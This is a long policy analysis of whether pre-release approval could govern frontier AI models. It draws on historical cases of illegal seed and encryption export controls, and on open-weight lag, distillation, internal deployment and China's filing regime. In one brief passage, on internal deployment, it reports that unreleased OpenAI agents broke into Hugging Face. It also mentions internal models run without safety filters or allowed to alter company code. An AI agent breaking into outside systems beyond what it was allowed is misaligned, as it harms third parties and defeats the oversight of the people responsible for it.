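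Scholars disagree about whether the authorities could have stopped the trade. *Stealth seeds* (Herring 2007) describes an "anarchic agrarian capitalism" beyond the control of firms and states. Ramaswami and colleagues think enforcement was possible, because hybrid cotton is hard to copy well. Seed saved from a hybrid plant loses much of its vigor, so the best illegal seed came from specialists who crossed the parent plants by hand, which takes about ten times as much labor as growing cotton. Police could have raided this fairly small group of producers and dealers without pursuing millions of farmers. Gujarat had the legal power to do this, but the seed was popular and the local producers had ties to politicians.

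Evidence from the neighboring state of Maharashtra supports their view. The state had no hybrid seed producers of its own, the legal supplier was based there, and illegal seed did not spread widely there in those years. But Maharashtra is now the center of a newer illegal trade in cotton that survives weedkiller. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) reports a field study that found this unapproved cotton on 24–30% of India's cotton area in 2025–26. Spraying costs farmers less than a tenth as much as weeding by hand. Seed-industry groups that want the trait approved supported the study, so they had an interest in a high figure.

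### Copied soybeans in Brazil

Soybeans are easier to copy than hybrid cotton, because a farmer can save part of one harvest and plant it the next year. In June 1998 Monsanto asked Brazil to approve soybeans that tolerate its weedkiller Roundup, and the national biosafety commission agreed in September. Greenpeace and a consumer group challenged the decision in court. According to *GMO Timeline in Brazil* (Borges, 2004), a federal judge banned their planting and sale in June 1999 until the government had settled its safety and labeling rules.

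Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, the southernmost state, were already smuggling modified soybean seed from Argentina, where it was legal. The state government wanted a zone free of modified crops and tried to enforce the ban. *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil* (Bauer, 2006) reports that in late 1999 officials ran 700 tests on grain silos, seized 3,588 sacks of soybeans (about 215 tonnes) and referred 24 growers to the federal police. Farmers' organizations responded with road blocks, and in December the state parliament stopped the enforcement on the grounds that it was a federal matter. The main seed producer estimated that illegal soy made up 30% of the state's crop, while the state's agriculture secretary found only 4% with his own test kits.

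By 2003 modified soybeans made up an estimated 80% of the state's crop, according to Schnepf's *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (2003), a report for the US Congress. Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003) gives a ministry figure for all of Brazil of 6 million tonnes out of 49 million. Full enforcement would have meant burning those crops and imprisoning growers for one to three years. Even the environment minister, who opposed the soybeans, accepted that this would greatly damage Brazilian farming.

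The government therefore issued temporary decrees. One in March 2003 let farmers sell that year's harvest. Another in September let them plant seed they had saved themselves, which in practice limited planting to Rio Grande do Sul (Agência Brasil, *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop*, 2003). A permanent law took effect on March 28, 2005 (WIPO, *Law No. 11.105 of March 24, 2005 (Biosafety Law), Brazil*, 2005). Modified varieties now cover 99% of the country's soybean area, according to Castro's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025).

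The ban failed in Rio Grande do Sul, but it delayed adoption in most of Brazil. In 2003 the US Department of Agriculture estimated that 10–20% of the Brazilian crop was modified, while the share in Argentina was close to 100%. Farmers in the center and north largely kept to conventional soybeans. Bauer argues that they profited because European food companies wanted unmodified soy while the EU was approving no new modified crops. These farmers had less reason to break the law than the Indian cotton growers did, and most lived much farther from the Argentine border than farmers in Rio Grande do Sul.

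### Encryption and export licenses

Software is cheaper to copy than any seed. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition. Firms could sell it freely at home but needed a State Department license to export it. The license requirement was meant to keep foreign messages readable for American intelligence agencies, not to protect buyers from a bad product, but legally it was still an approval rule, applied at export.

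In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail. Someone posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, because US export rules did not cover printed matter. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into working software.

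Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, did ask in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him that he would need a license. He sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it made people get official permission before speaking. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but it withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the court ruled again. A developer who wanted to publish model weights might make the same argument against an American approval rule for AI. Courts might treat weights differently from Bernstein's code, since people can read source code but learn almost nothing from reading a list of weights.

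Large companies obeyed the licensing rules. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and everyone else a version with 40-bit keys, which the government let firms export after a quick review. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one message from the export version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The same method would have been hopeless against the American version, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, giving it 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many.

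Foreign programmers soon filled much of the gap. In Australia, Eric Young wrote a free library that supported Netscape's security system at full strength, and another programmer there released a patch that restored 128-bit encryption to the export browser. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let firms export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after one technical review, and let programmers post public source code if they notified the government.

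The licenses therefore failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. They did delay its everyday use, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, and for about five years American firms shipped browsers with weak encryption abroad. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the rules had also held back strong encryption inside the United States, because firms disliked the expense of making two versions. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them. In 2015, long after the rules had ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

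Hoffman and colleagues counted products, not users, so their survey doesn't measure how much foreign encryption people used. It does show why American firms lobbied so hard against a rule that bound them but not their foreign competitors.

### How many developers can build a frontier model

The number of frontier developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified 12 developers that had probably trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure as its compute threshold for stricter duties.

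Far fewer developers compete to build the strongest models. In late 2026 the best public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta had spent heavily to catch up, but in November its Muse Wonder model scored 44 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were also close behind the leaders. These companies are few enough that a regulator could meet with all their heads at once, although an American regulator could not compel the Chinese ones to attend.

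These companies resemble drug firms in the ways that matter for an applicant. They spend heavily before they earn anything, need paying customers and investors, and expect to make most of their money from models they have not yet released. But Carpenter and Ezell observe that officials know far less about the AI industry than about banks or drug firms, partly because nobody has regulated it. Banks file hundreds of figures with their regulators every quarter, and US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

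Copying a model costs far less than making one. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) put the cost of the computing power used to train it at about $170 million. At nine cents a gigabyte, a cloud company would charge about $73 to send out a copy, less than one two-millionth of the training cost. The transfer would take under two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, though running the copy would still require several expensive chips.

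### How far open-weight models lag behind

An approval rule that covered only the leading closed models would lose much of its effect if equally good open-weight models appeared soon afterward. In November 2024, Epoch AI's *How far behind are open models?* compared when open and closed models first reached the same scores on several tests. The open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test, and by about a year overall.

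The group later combined the results of many tests into a single index of capability. In October 2025 it used this index to report that the best open-weight models had taken an average of about three months to match the best models of any kind. According to a related Epoch AI estimate from January 2026, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. The two averages differ partly because the first includes American open-weight models such as Meta's.

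Both figures may understate the gap. A developer can train a model to score highly on well-known tests without making it equally good at other work, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. Even so, the best open-weight models at the end of 2026 were only months behind the best public ones.

The lag limits how long a hold can last before it favors developers who do not apply. Suppose the leading closed models need approval, foreign open-weight models do not, and the open-weight models are finished seven months later. With a 30-day hold, the approved models still reach the public six months ahead. With a one-year hold, the unapproved models come out five months before the approved ones, and anyone who wants the best available model has a strong reason to download one. If the lag is three months, the unapproved models come out first under any hold longer than about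 90 days.

### What distillation contributes

This calculation assumes that followers make progress on their own. If they rely on distillation, a hold on the leading model also delays them, because they cannot train on that model's answers until it is available. In the extreme case, a follower can do nothing until the leader's model comes out, so it stays the same distance behind however long the hold lasts. A hold's effect on open-weight models therefore depends partly on how much of their ability comes from distillation.

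Experiments show that distillation can transfer particular skills very well. The fine-tuning by Muennighoff and colleagues was a small example, since their worked solutions came from a Google model. In early 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a smaller model from Alibaba, with about 32 billion weights, on roughly 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead taught a model of the same size to reason by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47% and the training cost more.

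Distillation is less effective at copying everything a model can do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but the copies had mostly picked up its confident style. On tasks the training examples did not cover, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The quality of the model being trained seems to matter a great deal, and the Chinese companies that now distill American models start with strong models of their own.

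American companies say that such distillation is happening on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. The exchanges were too few to replace the main training run, but they could have made a large difference to the fine-tuning that follows it.

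On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had been distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, while two people who knew the Chinese developers said it was only one of several reasons.

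Nobody outside the companies can settle this from public evidence. The official has an interest in stressing distillation, because it suggests that China's progress depends on American work, and people close to the developers have an interest in playing it down. The experiments fit the view that distillation is only part of what shortens the lag. If so, a long hold on American models would slow Chinese open-weight developers somewhat, but they could still catch up with the models available to the American public.

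### Leaked and stolen weights

A developer can lose control of a model without choosing to publish it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them on a public message board, and Meta could not get them back. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

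Thieves might also break in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, lists 38 ways an attacker could try to steal a model. Some defenses rely on the size of the files. If a company limited the data leaving its secure network to one megabit per second, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days, giving security staff a good chance of noticing. Anthropic adopted such limits in 2025. But delaying a release would give thieves more time to steal a model that the public did not yet have, so a regulator who required a delay would have good reason to check the developer's security as well.

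### Few makers and many holders

A government could probably delay a model's first release because there are few frontier developers. It would know whom to watch, and most of the companies in its territory would probably comply, as Netscape did. Copying makes little difference as long as the weights stay inside the company.

Copying also does little to undermine a rule that slows research at the frontier. A farmer who copied Bt cotton in 2002 had a useful crop for years, but a copied AI model soon falls behind newer ones. Whoever copied it could fine-tune it, but for now would still need an enormous amount of computing power to build its successor. The number of companies able to do that may grow, since training a model of any given ability becomes cheaper each year.

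Copying is a much bigger problem for a rule meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers can still do so after better models appear, although defenders may also have better tools by then. Once the model has been copied, no single company can withdraw it. By 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models that other people had made from its open-weight Qwen family. Carpenter and Ezell note that people who adapt and use a model often lack the money, expertise and inside information its developer has for testing it properly. Even if they all applied for approval, no agency could review so many models one by one.

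India and Brazil show that officials may give up on enforcement once a copied product is widespread and popular. Both governments could identify at least some of the people involved and had the legal power to destroy the crops, but they gave way because enforcement would have hurt many farmers who were doing well. A government that tried to recall an open-weight model after thousands of businesses had built products on it would face similar pressure, and most of the copies would be harder to find than a field of cotton.

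## Control at the point of sale and technologies used everywhere

A regulator that refuses to approve a product depends on other people to keep it from buyers. For older technologies, these people include pharmacists, grain traders and inspectors, who turn away unapproved products, often because they would lose a license or a customer by handling them. An AI developer can reach users without most of these intermediaries, and it can use a model internally before offering it to anyone else.

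### Who enforces a refusal

American law puts licensed doctors and pharmacists between drug firms and patients. A 1951 federal law made many drugs available only on prescription, and a doctor or pharmacist who supplies an unapproved drug risks losing the right to practice. Insurers add a financial barrier by paying only for the drugs on their formularies, which is why Carpenter and Ezell describe the insurance market as an unofficial regulator. They also note that some people avoid these controls, for example by taking dietary supplements for their supposed health effects or growing their own cannabis.

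Grain buyers can enforce one government's refusal to approve a crop on farmers in another country. The Swiss company Syngenta began selling American farmers an insect-resistant maize called Agrisure Viptera for the 2011 season. The United States had approved it, but China had not. Bunge, a large grain trader, refused to accept the maize that year because it exported to China. In November 2013 Chinese inspectors found the trait in American cargoes and began turning them away. China did not approve the trait until December 2014. Many farmers who had never planted Viptera sued Syngenta over the fall in maize prices, and in 2017 the company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion.

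A reactor's owner needs a license for the site, permission to load fuel and a connection to the grid, so even a finished plant can be blocked. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost more than $5 billion, but state and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant never sold power commercially. Its owner had already agreed to close it by the time the NRC granted a full-power license in 1989.

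### Routes from an AI developer to its users

A government that wanted to keep an unapproved AI model from the public would have to close several routes.

| Route | Who could close it | How users might still get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website and servers | The developer, or internet providers | Software that disguises the user's location |
| Cloud platforms that resell models | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | Directly from the developer |
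| App stores | Apple and Google | Through a web browser |
| Corporate purchasing | The buyer's legal and security staff | Employees' personal accounts |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Existing copies and file-sharing networks |

Control is strongest while the model stays on the developer's servers. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while Italians used tools for getting around internet blocks more. Programmers are better than most people at evading a block, so the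 ChatGPT block probably kept ordinary users out for longer.

Open-weight models are harder to stop. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores after the same authority asked how the company handled personal data. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, and within days Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their cloud platforms. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends making hosting sites suspend or retire models that prove harmful, and wants cloud companies to help remove them. This would keep many casual users from getting the models but would not remove copies that people already had.

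Corporate purchasing is the closest equivalent to an insurer's formulary. Banks and hospitals have their own regulators and would be reluctant to buy a model the government had refused to approve. A developer that couldn't sell through cloud providers or to companies could therefore lose a large part of its sales, even if determined individuals still got access to the model.

### Models at work before any sale

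The largest gap in control at the point of sale is that a developer can benefit from an AI model without selling it. While a drug firm cannot earn back its investment from a molecule that stays in the laboratory, an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write software, generate training data and run experiments, all of which help build the next model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally. They now do so routinely. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, which it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, data generation and autonomous tasks, and had no plans to release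 it. A regulator who reviewed models only before release would not have received an application for Model 2.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources, that staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models internal permanently. Some of them doubt that anyone can make the strongest models safe enough to release. An unreleased version of Claude had recently produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

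#### How much unreleased models speed up research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Models are also taking over parts of the research. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

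In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and how much of it the agents could close. Two people had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

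These results do not mean that research as a whole has become many times faster. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August it judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Writing code faster presumably does little to speed up experiments that are waiting for chips. The August estimate is probably the better guide to the pace of progress because it covers the research as a whole, not how productive each person feels.

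#### What a hold on release would leave untouched

A hold on release would delay sales while this research continued. The company could even earn money from a model it never released by selling what the model produced. Mills describes the idea of keeping the strongest models inside the company and offering outsiders products built with them in fields such as science and mathematics. If such a model designed a new medicine, only the medicine would need approval.

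A long hold on sales could slow research by cutting the developer's income, but a regulator would have to control training or internal use to slow it directly. Some proposals would require licenses for these activities.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace gaps in the regulation of companies' internal use of AI to an assumption from ordinary product law that a firm finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that its legal duties begin when the product enters the market. They examined European, Californian and New York law and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use, but they require only summaries of the risks and leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Officials could enforce the federal bill's rules only after a company released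 a system to outsiders. The EU's AI Act covers some systems that a company puts into service for its own use but exempts those built solely for scientific research. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is unclear whether the act applies to frontier companies' internal use at all.

The older regulators begin oversight before the point of sale. Drug firms have to submit their plans before they test a drug on people, and the NRC keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. Officials have no comparable view of what happens inside an AI company. They may not know that an unreleased model exists, because it has no customers to complain about it and no independent researchers to test it.

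The version a company uses internally may also be more dangerous than the one a regulator would eventually review. Kwon and Casper note that developers often give their staff "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal models change the company's code or start training runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's contractors used models without one of the company's main safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

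### One judgment for thousands of uses

Even if every model needed approval before release, officials would have trouble deciding what to approve. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, because a side effect that is tolerable in a cancer treatment may be unacceptable in a headache treatment. Doctors can then prescribe the drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, originally an epilepsy drug, the off-label share was 83%.

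Drug regulation copes with off-label use partly because a trained doctor, who can be sued, decides whether each patient should have the drug. Insurers can also refuse to pay for off-label prescriptions. Manufacturers may not promote unapproved uses, and in 2004 Pfizer's subsidiary Warner-Lambert agreed to pay $430 million for doing so with gabapentin.

A general-purpose AI model has no single approved condition and no prescriber. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the FDA's method, which mostly judges devices in narrow contexts, may miss a general model's unexpected abilities and its effects on society as a whole.

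Suppose a model's help with ordinary software is worth 100 a year to society and its help in finding security flaws is worth 30 to defenders, while attackers use the same skill to do 60 of harm. Approving the model brings a net benefit of 70, but the regulator has to accept the attacks, because preventing them by refusing the model would also give up 130 of benefits. If attackers become more skilled and the harm rises to 140, the net benefit falls to −10 and the regulator should refuse the model, even though it is as useful as ever to everyone else. In practice, officials would not know any of these numbers, which would change as people found new uses.

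The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to such refusals in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that a refusal restricts companies and lawful users in order to stop a small number of criminals. They would rather spend money on defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as fixing flaws in hospitals' software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work, which needs many agencies and businesses to act together. These defenses would also do little about a model that caused harm inside the company that built it.

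### Approving uses instead of models

A government could instead require approval for each risky use. The Ada Lovelace Institute would leave this part of its scheme to existing agencies, each in its own field. A financial regulator, for example, might review a system that decides who gets a loan.

Requiring approval for each specific use of AI would restore much of what made drug approval workable. Officials can test a loan system against a known purpose and count its mistakes. The bank that wants to use it is easy to find and could lose its license. Medical software is the most developed example, since the FDA already reviews the finished device and not the underlying model.

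But people can use a general product for the same purpose without anyone's approval. The FDA's authority over software depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so a program sold to diagnose disease needs review, while a general chatbot usually does not. Using a chatbot for medical questions resembles off-label prescribing, except that no doctor is involved. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

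Approval by use also does not stop people who would never apply, such as criminals. A single flaw in a popular model could appear in hundreds of separately approved products, which is one reason the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the model itself checked too. Approving uses can slow adoption in the fields it covers, but it does not delay the model's release or slow frontier research.

### Whether safety rules already slow adoption

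Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in high-risk fields is already slow. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argues that each has its own speed limits. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because complex models are harder to check, and cite the FDA and the EU's AI Act as examples of regulation that enforces caution.

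Their evidence that adoption is slow is stronger than their evidence that the need for permission causes it. Many of the 50 uses needed no approval, so the organizations involved may have preferred methods they understood. One example they cite also shows how quickly a poor product can spread without review. Without any FDA review, hundreds of American hospitals installed a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use it missed two-thirds of cases. It had apparently done well in Epic's own tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

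#### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a better test, because California requires separate permits for testing them and for carrying the public.

| Date | Decision in California |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | Companies may test self-driving cars on public roads with a safety driver, if they have a permit |
| October 2018 | Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, receives the first permit to test without a driver |
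| September 2021 | Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo may offer rides to the public, Waymo only with a safety driver |
| August 2023 | Both may charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |
| October 2023 | The state suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| November 2026 | The state bars Waymo's cars from freeways |

Waymo had about 250 cars in San Francisco in August 2023 and about 1,000 in the wider Bay Area by November 2025. Its whole US fleet was then about 2,500 cars, fewer than one in 100,000 of the country's vehicles.

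The permits probably explain only a small part of this slow start. Arizona relied mainly on companies' own statements that their cars met its rules, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Yet in late 2025 it had only about 500 cars in the Phoenix area, half as many as in the Bay Area. San Francisco is harder to drive in but is a bigger market. In both places, Waymo had to develop a safe enough car and then buy a fleet. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give regulation a "small but helpful role". They note that an AI program can learn chess by playing against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

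The power to withdraw a permit had a much clearer effect. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and officials accused the company of withholding video of the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loss of the permits is a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo.

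In November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from state freeways after finding that they posed an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier. The state could withdraw permission for freeway driving alone because the cars are visible, their owner is known and the police can stop them. It would have much more trouble stopping people from using a chatbot for one forbidden purpose.

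The delay was longer for trucks. In August 2026, the developers Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test self-driving trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Aurora had begun hauling freight without a driver in Texas in the spring of 2025. The California permits were still not secure, because days before they were issued the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the new rules repealed.

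#### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act is a weaker example of regulation slowing adoption, because most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most such uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some companies may already have dropped or delayed products in anticipation, but nobody can yet measure the duties' effects in practice.

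### Adoption where nobody needs permission

Adoption has been extremely fast where people need no permission. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), and 1.2 billion according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Approval rules don't fully explain why driverless cars have spread more slowly, since a chatbot needs no factory and its mistakes rarely kill anyone. But growth this fast would leave a regulator little time to act after release, because hundreds of millions of people might be relying on the product by the time officials had evidence of harm.

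Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most did so rarely, and it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They compare AI with electricity, which took almost 40 years to produce large productivity gains because factories had to rearrange their machines and their work around it. Those estimates are more than two years old, and models can now do much longer tasks, so the share is probably much higher today. But if companies need years to reorganize around a new model, a 30-day hold on its release would make little difference to how soon the economy benefits.

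Attackers can use a new model without reorganizing how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their 2026 essay that slow adoption by businesses offers no protection against someone who wants to use a model to break into a computer. They think restricting access can delay attackers by a few months at most, because open-weight models are close behind, but that testing before release could help if defenders used the time to prepare. A short delay may therefore affect security more than the economy, since a month is long enough to repair some software but too short to change how most companies work.

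## China's registration of public generative AI services

China has screened generative AI services before public release since 2023, longer than any other country. The screening delayed the first Chinese chatbots by months, but it has had little visible effect on newer models from companies that already had an approved service.

### Which services need permission

The legal basis for registration is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to supply text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other companies' software can call. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Under these rules, a Chinese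 developer can train a frontier model, use it internally and sell it abroad without asking permission.

A public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials place nearly all public chatbots and image generators in this category.

The Interim Measures take their filing requirement from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days after launch, so on paper it looks like a notification. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's article based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the process was much stricter for generative AI companies. They had to give officials test accounts before launch and often had to retrain the model several times before the officials were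 satisfied.

Scholars disagreed about whether this registration amounted to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they considered a model safe. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, so for most public chatbots the filing is a form of pre-market approval. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but that some companies may repeat this process for a long time.

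### Tests, documents and review

A company that offers its own model needs a full filing, while one whose product only calls a model that someone else has already filed needs a simpler registration with the local internet office.

The boundary between the simpler route and a full filing is partly unsettled, according to *企业AI备案了吗？*, an analysis by two Chinese lawyers (Zhu and Lü, 2026). Writing new instructions for a filed model, or connecting it to a company's documents, normally leaves the product on the simpler route. A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public normally needs a full filing. Fine-tuning may also require one, but China has no numerical threshold like the European Union's one-third rule. Officials consider whether the weights and abilities have changed and who controls the result.

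A company making a full filing first tests its own service. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, lists 31 risks and sets pass marks.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out prohibited content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
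| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions. Under the standard, a company also should not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

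A sample of 1,000 questions separates better models from worse ones fairly sharply. A model that answers 8% of such questions unacceptably would pass about 99% of the time, but one that answers 12% unacceptably would pass only about 3% of the time. One person checking an answer a minute would finish in about 17 hours, so the months that companies report waiting must come mostly from retraining, repeated rounds of testing and official review.

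The company sends the local office its assessment, its test questions, its rules for labeling data, its user agreement and a list of blocked keywords, which should have at least 10,000 entries. Lawyers gave Bit Wise conflicting accounts of what happens next. Some said local officials tested the model themselves, and others said they only forwarded the papers. The central CAC gives the final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product.

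Later versions get much less scrutiny. Under the standard, companies are to repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update. The Interim Measures also provide for amending a filing, but the CAC recorded only one amended filing in September and October 2026, when its list had more than 1,100 services. Chinese developers surely updated far more than one model in those two months. The arrangement resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that companies do not have to list planned changes in advance.

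### Number of services and waiting times

The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The April 2026 figures come from Zhu and Lü. The last two rows are based on the latest official notice, the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

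| Date | Services with a full filing | Products on the simpler route |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
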